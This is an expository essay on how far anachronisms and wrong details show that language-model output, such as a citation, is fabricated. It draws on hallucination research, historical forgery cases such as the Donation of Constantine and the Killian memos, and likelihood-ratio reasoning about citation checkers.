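# Anachronisms and Wrong Details as Signs of Fabricated Content in Language Model Output

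## Confabulation, stale knowledge and other kinds of error

Large language models sometimes present invented sources, events and records as fact, and the inventions often contain small errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three models were asked for the title of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

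Any of these answers would look plausible in a footnote, because the titles suit the field and the years are close. A reader who knows Kalai's career would still notice a wrong year in all three and a wrong university in two, and might correctly conclude that a machine had made the whole thing up. Whether an anachronism or a wrong detail reliably shows fabrication in general depends on what else produces such errors and how often.

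### How a model arrives at a date

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

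Developers first set these probabilities in pretraining, where they adjust the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The resulting network of numbers contains no table of people and birthdays, so a model without a search tool has nowhere to look them up.

Countless similar sentences in the training text show a language model that a date almost certainly follows the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and what a date looks like, but no such pattern links this name to a particular day. If the training text repeats the birthday often, the model assigns the correct date a high probability. If the birthday appears once or never, the probability is spread over many days, and the model outputs one anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for this birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the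 correct date is in autumn.

They also proved a lower bound on such errors. The proof starts from an easier job than writing, which is to look at a finished statement and mark it valid or invalid. Any model that writes can do this job too: count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. On a test set that mixes valid statements and random errors half and half,

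$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, a gap that pretraining tends to shrink. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model can't tell true from false birthdays that never appeared in its training text, so for those the misclassification rate approaches one half and the bound approaches 1.

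For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

This account does not explain invented references well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat a paper's title many times, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the same work published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This is a conjecture, and it only partly explains the best-known kind of fabrication.

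### Why the guess reaches the reader

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly so that it declines questions it cannot answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches the circuit off and the model answers. When the question concerns an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" signal, the model quite consistently responded that Batkin plays chess.

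The same failure happens without any intervention by researchers when a person's name is familiar to the model but nothing else about them is. If other models work similarly, this would help explain why fabricated content so often combines a real person with false details.

The way developers grade models also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, one gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the rest gave none.

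The effect shows up in rankings on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points per mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points.

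### Hallucination and confabulation

These errors are usually called hallucinations, but researchers disagree on what the term covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. In question answering it now mostly means a false statement about the world. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call that a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher may call it correct.

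Liu and colleagues settle disputes over what counts as hallucination by requiring everyone to name the reference they take as true. Output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. Claims that the reference can't settle are labeled "unknown", which might include a citation that nobody can find. For judging sources, it is more useful to define hallucination broadly, as model output that presents false or unsupported content as fact.

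A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with an arbitrary, plausible invention. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the technical definition, applying the word to claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary here means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random choice among tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Semantic entropy, the paper's measure of how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, is based on this instability.

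The two descriptions do not quite match. In Anthropic's experiment, the answer "chess" was entirely made up, yet the model gave it almost every time. A gap-filling answer can be stable if one guess is much more probable than the rest.

Neurologists used the word "confabulation" first, and they use it differently. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines it as statements or actions that unintentionally clash with the patient's history, background, and present or future situation. Patients mostly report habits and repeated events as if they were single episodes, and bizarre stories make up less than 5 percent of cases. One 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, was asked how her illness began. She said that a sore throat had kept her home from school and that her mother had called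 the doctor, which would sound plausible to someone who didn't know her age and diagnosis.

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* summarizes one theory that such reports are true memories displaced in time. According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gap-filling, the sense of confabulation closest to the AI usage, explains only some clinical cases. The analogy is therefore limited, because the woman presumably did once stay home from school with a sore throat, but nobody ever wrote the Harvard dissertation.

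### What else produces the same error

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that people often conflate when they talk about hallucination. Output is grounded if the training data support it, and correct if it is true. The claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains is grounded, because many texts repeat it, but false. A model can also make up a paper title that happens to exist but was not in its training data, though Agrawal and colleagues found this quite rare. Confabulations are ungrounded and wrong. (Philosophers of memory have a parallel debate, in which *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a patient's confabulation can be accurate.) Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so Agrawal and colleagues searched the web for the exact title as a proxy for groundedness.

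Stale knowledge is grounded information that was true when the training data were written but no longer is, such as the name of a minister who has since left office. Every model's training data stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and without a search tool the model cannot pick up later changes. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reviews a classification that lists outdated information and missing knowledge as separate causes of error. Other classifications do not separate them as clearly. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts outdated, anachronistic and wrongly dated statements under the single heading "temporal disorientation". This is convenient for a survey, but someone checking whether a source exists needs to distinguish the three.

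A learned misconception, like the 10 percent claim, was never true. The model repeats it consistently because the training text does. Farquhar and colleagues don't count such errors as confabulation because they are consistent. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and false statements that training has rewarded.

In a copying or formatting slip, the model has the right information available but reproduces it incorrectly. Brunello gives the example of a source text that puts the Eiffel Tower at 330 meters, or 1,083 feet, and an answer that puts it at 1,083 meters. The model copied a number from the source with the wrong unit rather than inventing one.

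Human authors also make mistakes unaided, and the 2025 paper on hallucination by Kalai and colleagues contains what looks like one. Its formula for the penalty for a mistake, $t/(1-t)$, gives 3 at a threshold of 0.75, but the paper prints 2. The 2026 version has 3. A reader who took faulty arithmetic as proof of machine fabrication would have rejected a genuine source.

### Three signals

The terms so far describe how an error came about, but a reader with only the finished text sees a detail that does not fit. Three kinds of misfit matter most.

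An anachronism is a detail that could not have existed, or no longer existed, at the date the text assigns to it. Outdated knowledge can explain a detail that is too old for its date, but not one that is too new. A report dated this year that treats a dissolved ministry as current may only reflect a writer or training data that is out of date. If an essay dated 2019 discusses ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, someone may have revised the essay later or put the wrong date on it, but outdated knowledge cannot be the cause.

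A domain-detail error is a mistake about the conventions or facts of a field that an insider would notice and an outsider would miss. The standard example is a judge placed on the wrong court. Lawyers spotted errors of this kind in the invented decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case.

A detail is impossible if a fixed rule or record excludes it. For example, the calendar has no 31 June, and Kalai's recorded doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2001 excludes a Harvard dissertation in 2005, unless he took a second degree. Failing to find something is weaker evidence of fabrication. A search may find no trace of "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", the title DeepSeek produced, only because the catalog is incomplete.

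The signals overlap. A letter from Albert Einstein dated 1960 is an anachronism and also impossible, since he died in 1955.

### Hard cases

Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Suppose a memo credits a report from October 2025 to the AI Safety Institute, which is an anachronism. The report may be real, and a model with older training data, or an official out of habit, used the old name. Or a model may have confabulated the report and attached the old name to it. The memo reads the same in both cases, so the only way to tell is to look for the report.

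Suppose a bibliography lists "Why Language Models Hallucinate", *Nature*, 2026. *Nature* published no article with that title. The title comes from a 2025 preprint, while the journal and year come from its successor, which was published under a different title. A model could mix up the two, but so could a doctoral student or a reference manager that merged two records. Whoever made the error, it would be wrong to call the work fabricated, because it exists.

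When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The model invented the link between the author and the paper. Anyone in the field would notice this domain-detail error, but a catalog search for the title alone would miss it because the paper is real.

Suppose an article gives sotorasib's target as KRAS G12D instead of G12C. This might be a confabulation, a typing error or a fault in the training text. Farquhar and colleagues could classify the error because they could question the model again, which a reader of the article cannot do. Even access to the model does not always settle the cause of an error. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish cases where the model lacks the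 right answer from cases where it has the required knowledge but still answers wrongly. They found the second kind across models and datasets, so wrong answers do not always fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

If minutes record a meeting on 31 June, the date is impossible, but the meeting may well have taken place on the 30th. Typists make this mistake too, so the wrong date doesn't establish whether the meeting happened.

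*Fabrications with no visible errors.* In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three models what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. Claude's answer was "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A reader has two reasons to doubt this, since no word in the name begins with B and a privately held fund would not trade on a public exchange. ChatGPT's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy" both fit the letters. They contain no date to check and break no rule, so a reader looking for wrong details would miss both.

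## How examiners use anachronisms to expose forged documents

People looked for details that do not fit a text's supposed date long before language models existed. Their best-known success was exposing the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine the Great supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I his palace, his crown, and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Constantine died in 337, but the decree dates from at least four centuries later, in the eighth or ninth century. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine until the fifteenth century, and at least ten popes cited it.

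In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked the Donation of Constantine in a polemic available in English as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla had an interest in the outcome, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was disputing Italian territory with the pope. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa had anticipated some of his arguments seven years earlier, and Christopher Coleman, Valla's translator, thinks Cusa handled part of the subject better. But Valla was more exhaustive, and he made effective use of a new kind of evidence, the history of how people had used particular words.

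### Satraps in Rome

In the decree, Constantine acts "together with all our satraps" and the Senate. Satraps were governors in ancient Persia, and Valla asked, "Whoever heard of satraps being mentioned in the councils of the Romans?"

Valla reasoned that if the decree was genuine, Constantine's secretaries wrote it, and they knew the titles of the emperor's officials. Old stones, bronze tablets and coins preserve the wording of real Roman decrees, with the letters S.C. ("by decree of the Senate") or S.P.Q.R. ("the Senate and the Roman People"). Satraps do not appear in them, and Valla could not remember reading of one even in a Roman province. Constantine's secretaries were therefore unlikely to have put satraps in a decree, let alone ahead of the Senate. A later writer who thought satraps belonged at any great ruler's court might well have done so.

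Another of Valla's arguments needs almost no outside knowledge. The decree places the pope above four other leading churches, including the one at Constantinople. Later in the decree, Constantine says he plans to build a city in "the province of Byzantia" and name it after himself. That city is Constantinople, so the emperor gives the pope authority over the church of a city not yet built. Valla added that Byzantium was a town, not a province.

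The crown is a subtler mistake. The decree describes it as a diadem of pure gold and gems, but according to Valla an emperor's diadem was made of cloth. The crown is classed here as a domain-detail error and Constantinople as an anachronism. The date at the end is impossible because it names Constantine, in his fourth term, and Gallicanus as the two consuls of the year. Constantine's fourth term was in 315, and Gallicanus held office in 317.

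Valla's arguments vary in quality. Roger Pearse, who says he is no scholar, reviewed each of them in *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla* (2001). He found the core sound but rejected some points, including one that relied on another forged document. The satraps argument also needs a small correction, because some Roman officials did hold that title. In an appendix to Johannes Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007), the historian Wolfram Brandes notes that the empire had satraps in Armenia until the emperor Justinian abolished them in 536. Brandes considers it more than improbable that this frontier office inspired the forger, so the argument's conclusion still holds.

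The same word has been much less useful for identifying the real author. Coleman lists "satraps" among the expressions that point to the papal writing office, probably under Pope Paul I (757–767). Brandes found only two uses in papal texts from the second half of the eighth century, both for officers of the Lombards, the popes' main enemies in Italy. He doubts that a papal clerk would have given Constantine's court the same title. Fried suspects the Frankish abbeys of Saint-Denis and Corbie, in the 830s. He argues that phrases shared with genuine papal letters show only that the forger had read those letters. An anachronism can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence against the supposed author without settling who wrote the document.

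### Comparing a document with its issuing office

Valla's approach later became a discipline called diplomatics, the critical study of documents, especially official charters. The French monk Jean Mabillon founded it in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, partly to defend charters against excessive suspicion. The Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroek had questioned the early royal charters of Saint-Denis, and Mabillon responded by showing that many such charters were genuine. Papenbroek conceded.

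Diplomatics works because clerks in a royal or papal writing office used set formulas, so the office's charters have predictable parts: an appeal to God, the ruler's titles, the grant itself, penalties for anyone who violates it, and a date with signatures. An examiner gathers undisputed charters from the same office and the same years, then compares the doubtful one with them part by part. If the doubtful charter gives the king a title he didn't adopt until ten years later, or lists a witness who was already dead, the examiner has to explain the discrepancy.

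Before this, people tended to trust a document because of where it was kept, so forgers deposited their work in temples and archives. The trick still works. In 2005 Britain's National Archives discovered that its wartime files contained planted forgeries about the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, some with laser-printed letterheads.

Comparing a document with known samples is reliable only if the samples are genuine. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had what it believed were Adolf Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had judged the writing to be Hitler's, but Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also forged some of the samples they used for comparison. After publication began, laboratory tests exposed the forgery by finding that the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until the 1950s.

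### Two disputes over typefaces

On 8 September 2004, two months before a US presidential election, CBS News broadcast a report based on four memos. Jerry Killian, George W. Bush's former commander in the Texas Air National Guard, had supposedly written them in 1972 and 1973. The memos suggested that Bush had ignored an order to take a medical examination and that senior officers wanted him treated gently.

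Within hours, bloggers pointed out that the memos' type was proportionally spaced, with an "i" narrower than an "m", and that one memo had a small raised "th". IBM had sold proportional typewriters since the 1940s, and a raised "th" appears in some of Bush's undisputed service records, so the bloggers who declared that no typewriter of the time could do this were wrong. One blogger made a better argument by retyping a memo in Microsoft Word with the default settings and getting an almost exact match, including the line breaks. A 1970s typewriter might have had any one of these features, but it is hard to see how it would reproduce the whole layout of a program written decades later.

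A memo dated August 1973 also complains of pressure from General Walter Staudt, who had retired the year before. He could still have exerted influence in retirement, so this anachronism is weaker evidence of forgery than it looks.

CBS conceded that it could not prove the memos authentic and should not have used them. A typewriter expert consulted by its outside review panel concluded that they came from a computer, but the panel reached no definitive finding on authenticity. CBS had only photocopies, so nobody could test the ink or paper. Killian's former secretary said that she had not typed the memos, but that they reflected what he thought at the time. The memos were very likely fake, but that doesn't settle how the Guard treated Bush. The historian Cesare Baronius made the same distinction around 1600, when he rejected Constantine's decree as apocryphal but insisted that the gift had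 happened.

The other dispute arose from the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of offshore company records that drew attention to London apartments linked to the family of Nawaz Sharif, then Pakistan's prime minister. His daughter Maryam Nawaz produced a declaration, dated February 2006 and typed in Calibri, that she was only a trustee for her brother. Robert Radley, a British document examiner engaged by the investigators, reported in 2017 that Calibri had not been commercially available before 31 January 2007. The investigators concluded that the declaration was backdated.

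The weak point was the word "commercially". Microsoft had distributed test versions of its software with Calibri before 2006, and Radley acknowledged under cross-examination that the font had been available in that form. Calibri's designer, Lucas de Groot, thought it very unlikely that anyone would have used test software for an official document. This seems right, since most lawyers' offices don't use test versions of operating systems. But because those versions existed, the font made the document's date improbable rather than impossible. A court convicted Maryam Nawaz in 2018, and the Islamabad High Court acquitted her in 2022. The Supreme Court had removed her father from office in 2017 on a different ground, that he had failed to declare income.

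### How the method goes wrong

As the two typeface disputes show, examiners often date the first appearance of something too late. They know when a product went on sale or when a word entered the dictionary, and both usually happen some time after the first use.

Copying is another source of error, and it misled Valla himself. He ridiculed the forger for having Constantine mention people "subject to the government of the Roman church", since they could hardly have been its subjects before the decree made them so. In the standard edition of the medieval law book Valla was quoting, they are subject to "glorious Rome", which raises no such problem. Either his copy was faulty or he misquoted it. The decree was forged anyway, but the same error in a genuine decree would have drawn the same ridicule. Pearse points out that a corrupted text could in principle even explain the satraps.

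Careful forgers learn what examiners look for. Mark Hofmann, who sold forged Mormon and American documents in the 1980s, wrote on blank paper cut from old books, with ink he mixed from old recipes. Several experts accepted his work. Investigators exposed the forgeries after he had killed two people with bombs, partly because the artificially aged ink had cracked in a way visible under a microscope. Examiners catch the forgeries with obvious anachronisms, so the famous cases probably make the method look more reliable than it is.

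Finally, a genuine item can be unusual. The Grolier Codex, a painted Maya book, surfaced in Mexico in the 1960s without a proper record of its discovery. Eric Thompson, the leading Maya scholar of the time, rejected it as a fake. Its pages were painted on only one side, its figures mixed Maya and central Mexican styles, and its calendar of the planet Venus worked differently from the one already known. But only three other Maya books survive, a very small sample for judging what a Maya book must look like.

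In 2016 four scholars published a detailed defense of the codex, and in 2018 Mexico's national institute of anthropology announced that tests had confirmed it as a genuine work from the eleventh or twelfth century. Part of the defense reversed Valla's argument. The codex shows gods that scholars had not yet identified in 1964 and contains a blue pigment that no laboratory could then make, so a forger in the early 1960s would have had to guess both correctly.

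### Contradictions in testimony

Testimony usually has no typeface to examine, so lawyers and police often look for contradictions instead. Most people, including legal professionals, believe that liars contradict themselves and honest people don't. Psychologists have tested this by asking some volunteers to describe a real event and others to invent one.

In a 1994 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and A. Dalderop sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to make up a visit. In separate interviews, partners who lied agreed with each other more than partners who told the truth. *Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003) found the same in alibis from ten honest and ten lying pairs. Individual liars were also as consistent over two interviews as honest people, who added more new details the second time.

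The usual explanation is that liars prepare a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, which is unreliable. *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide from the British security research center CREST, likewise treats some contradictions as a natural result of memory. Someone who gives two different times for the same dinner may just be remembering badly.

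One measure of a cue's usefulness is its likelihood ratio (treated in the next section), which is how many times more often the cue occurs in one group than in the other. Across the experiments that had counted consistent and inconsistent details by 2013, the ratio for consistency as a sign of honesty ranged from 0.5 to 2. The 0.5 came from the zoo experiment, where consistency was a sign of lying. Inconsistency was a better sign of lying, with ratios between 4 and 8.4 in a few experiments, but these used automated questioning or made the task mentally demanding, for example by asking for a route in reverse order. For comparison, a properly conducted eyewitness identification has a ratio of around 15.

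Interviewers can improve their chances of detecting lies by asking questions that liars have not prepared for. Aldert Vrij and colleagues asked pairs of people what they had done in a restaurant, and liars agreed with their partners about as much as honest people did. The lying pairs contradicted each other more than the honest pairs when asked who had finished eating first.

Outside evidence helps most in detecting lies. Maria Hartwig and colleagues trained police recruits to let suspects in a staged theft tell their story before revealing evidence such as fingerprints. The trained recruits told liars from honest suspects with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for untrained recruits. When liars don't know what evidence the interviewer has, they tend to deny things it shows.

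*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* is a more recent analysis of 52 studies with about 4,370 participants, and it supports this ranking. It measures the gap between liars and honest people in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap was 0.05, effectively nothing, for consistency between one person's repeated statements. It was 0.22 for consistency within a single statement, a fragile result that rested mainly on rare contradictions. It was 1.38 for consistency with outside evidence.

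Most of these experiments used students who lied about trivial matters because a researcher told them to, so the exact numbers may not hold in police interviews. I still expect the ranking to hold, because a liar who has rehearsed his story still can't prepare for evidence he doesn't know about.

### What carries over to language models

The same reasoning applies to a model's output with little change. A checker takes a detail, asks what a genuine source would contain, and looks at an independent record. A judge on the wrong court is the same sort of evidence as a satrap in the Roman Senate. The same warnings apply, because a real court decision can contain a typing error and a real article can look odd.

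A forger, however, writes a false document for a purpose. Whoever wrote the Donation of Constantine wanted to strengthen the pope's position and built the text around that aim. Historians can ask who benefited and look for carelessness in the parts that mattered less to the forger. When a model invents a citation, it usually generates the author, year and page number one by one, without such a purpose. Each item may look plausible on its own, so the error is often in the combination, as when a real computer scientist was credited with a Harvard dissertation he never wrote.

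Forgers also tend to reveal their own period. The Donation's vocabulary narrowed its origin to about a century because its author used the language of his time. A model learns from texts of many periods, so a wrong detail in its output may come from any of them and doesn't necessarily show when the text was generated. Comparing formulas is probably less useful for model output too. A medieval forger might have seen a few dozen genuine charters, but a model has processed vast numbers of genuine court decisions and journal articles and can imitate their form very well. Checking names, dates and numbers is more useful. Model output usually has no paper or ink to examine, and its typeface shows only which program displayed the text.

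The research on testimony applies least to language models. Honest people contradict themselves because they are reconstructing something that happened, while liars stay consistent because they remember their story. A model asked about an invented source in two separate conversations may have no event to reconstruct and no earlier story to remember, so contradictions could be better evidence of invention in a model than in a person.

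## How much a wrong detail proves

The argument that wrong details reveal fabrication has three premises:

1. Invented content contains more errors of the relevant kind than genuine content.
2. Checkers can find those errors.
3. Genuine content seldom sets off the same alarm.

The argument fails if any one of these is false.

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks, because models also make mistakes about works that exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-4 entirely invented 18 percent of its references. Of the rest, 24 percent had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. At those rates, a list of 100 references would contain 18 invented ones and about 20 real ones with errors. Even if all the invented ones contained errors, slightly more than half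 of the references with errors would be real.

A wrong detail is weak evidence of fabrication when models often get the same detail wrong for real sources. Chelli and colleagues found in 2024 that models citing real medical papers gave the right DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, only 16 to 20 percent of the time. A wrong DOI from those models is therefore almost no evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

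Premise 2 fails when an invention contains nothing to check, like DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy", or when nobody checks it. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 76.7 percent of peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. A team of 16 needed about a month to go through the 2,530 citations that the paper's software had flagged.

Premise 3 can fail even when the genuine content has no errors, because the checking process introduces errors of its own. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched by hand for 464 suspicious references from computing education papers and could verify invented information in only 30. When they compared author names with the publisher's database, the most common problem was a faulty database entry for a reference that was correct in print. One entry listed the author Chesñevar as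 "Ches nevar".

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17 percent of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers were "phantoms". By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5 percent of the phantoms were real papers whose references the software had garbled while extracting text from PDF files. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which psychologists use to compare signs of lying, also combines the three premises in one number. It divides the probability of the evidence if the content is fabricated by its probability if the content is genuine:

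$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{fabricated})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

For an automatic check, the ratio is the share of invented items it flags divided by the share of genuine items it flags by mistake. A check that flags both kinds equally often has a ratio of 1 and is useless.

The ratio alone does not give the probability that a flagged item is invented. That also depends on the base rate, the share of invented items before any test. Bayes' theorem connects them:

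$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

Odds here are the number of invented items per genuine item. Prior odds are the odds before the check, and posterior odds are the odds after it. If 2 percent of items are invented, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

Forensic scientists use the same ratio in court reports. ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European network of forensic institutes, requires examiners to compare at least two accounts. Suppose an examiner finds glass fragments on the jacket of a suspect who either kicked in a window or was never near it. The examiner estimates how probable the fragments would be under each account, preferably before seeing the results, and divides one probability by the other. The report may express the ratio in words. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a ratio between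 2 and 10 is weak support, 10 to 100 moderate, 100 to 1,000 moderately strong and 1,000 to 10,000 strong.

The examiner leaves it to the court to judge how probable it is that the suspect broke the window, because that depends on the other evidence in the case. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. Someone would make the same mistake with references by reasoning that because a check flags only 1 percent of genuine ones, a flagged reference has only a 1 percent chance of being genuine.

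How much an error proves also depends on the alternative explanation. If the only alternative to "a model invented this" is a genuine reference with no mistakes, almost any error looks like strong evidence of invention. A fairer alternative is a genuine reference that a hurried author or a piece of software got wrong. ENFSI warns examiners not to choose an alternative because it maximizes the likelihood ratio.

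Measured ratios vary widely. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking programs on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 but also 36 of the 71 sound references, so it flagged problematic references at 1.9 times the rate of sound ones. The best program's ratio was 2.2, and another program flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones. These figures are rough because the references came from only three documents. Still, under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the current guidance for England and Wales, ratios between about 1 and 3 don't help decide between two accounts.

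Xu and colleagues got a much higher ratio, about 126, by measuring how closely a cited title matched the nearest title in any database. Half of the citations that language models generated fell at or below their cutoff, compared with 0.4 percent of citations to real papers.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 references (2 percent) are invented and the other 980 are genuine. A check flags 60 percent of the invented references and 1 percent of the genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio is 60.

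The check correctly flags 12 invented references and wrongly flags about 10 real ones, so a flagged reference has a 55 percent probability of being invented. The formula gives the same answer, since 60 × 1/49 is 1.22, and odds of 1.22 to 1 are a probability of 55 percent. The check also misses 8 invented references among the about 978 it doesn't flag, so an unflagged reference still has a 0.8 percent probability of being invented.

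Suppose the check catches only 15 percent of the invented references, perhaps because a better model makes fewer visible mistakes. The number of false alarms stays the same, but the number of true alarms drops to 3. If invented references are also rarer, most of those true alarms disappear too.

| Share invented | Share of invented items flagged | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Probability that a flagged item is invented |
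|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 12 | about 10 | 55% |
| 2% | 15% | 3 | about 10 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.75 | about 10 | 7% |

In the last row, about 13 of every 14 alarms are false, although the check still leaves 99 percent of genuine references alone.

Real base rates differ a lot between collections. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2025, 1.91 percent of references on the social science and law archive SSRN had nonexistent titles, compared with 0.21 percent on the biology archive bioRxiv. A check with a likelihood ratio of 60 would be right in about 54 percent of its alarms on SSRN and 11 percent on bioRxiv. An audit of biomedical papers found only 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. At that base rate,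 a check would need a ratio of about 24,000 for half its alarms to be right.

False alarms also add up over a document. If a check has an independent 1 percent chance of flagging each genuine reference, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It would be unfair to suspect the author because of one alarm alone.

### Impossible details and failed searches

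The more often an error occurs in genuine content, the less it can prove about fabrication, because its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that frequency. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references in a surgical journal, long before language models could have written them, and found 22 cases of wrong coauthor names but only two wrong first-page numbers. If genuine references get a coauthor wrong about one time in five, that error has a likelihood ratio of at most about 5, even if every invented reference contains it. For a wrong first page, the limit is about 50. The sample is small, but the two limits differ about tenfold.

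Impossible details can usually provide even stronger evidence of fabrication. One reference that Denny and colleagues found gave page 974 as the start of a paper in a conference's 2023 proceedings, but no paper starts there. The proceedings are a complete record, so a genuine reference could give that starting page only by mistake.

A failed search has many more innocent explanations, such as gaps in the catalog or a title the software misread. In a study by Denny and colleagues, the search engine Semantic Scholar could not match the titles of 239 references, but the researchers found only 13 references in the whole study that had no corresponding publication. The Forensic Science Regulator makes the same distinction for laboratory work, where "I found none of the material" is a fact but "None of the material was present" may not be.

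Suppose a search fails for 90 percent of invented references and 5 percent of genuine ones, a ratio of 18. Suppose also that an impossible page number appears in 20 percent of invented references and 0.1 percent of genuine ones, a ratio of 200. If 2 percent of references are invented, a failed search raises the probability that a reference is invented to 27 percent, and an impossible page number raises it to 80 percent. The impossible page number is much stronger evidence, although it appears in fewer of the invented references.

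Even an impossible detail does not prove fabrication, because the record that contradicts it may be wrong. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* reports that the publication year was missing or wrong for 31 of 274 references, in one case by 100 years. A checker who finds that a detail contradicts a database should look at the publication itself before drawing a conclusion.

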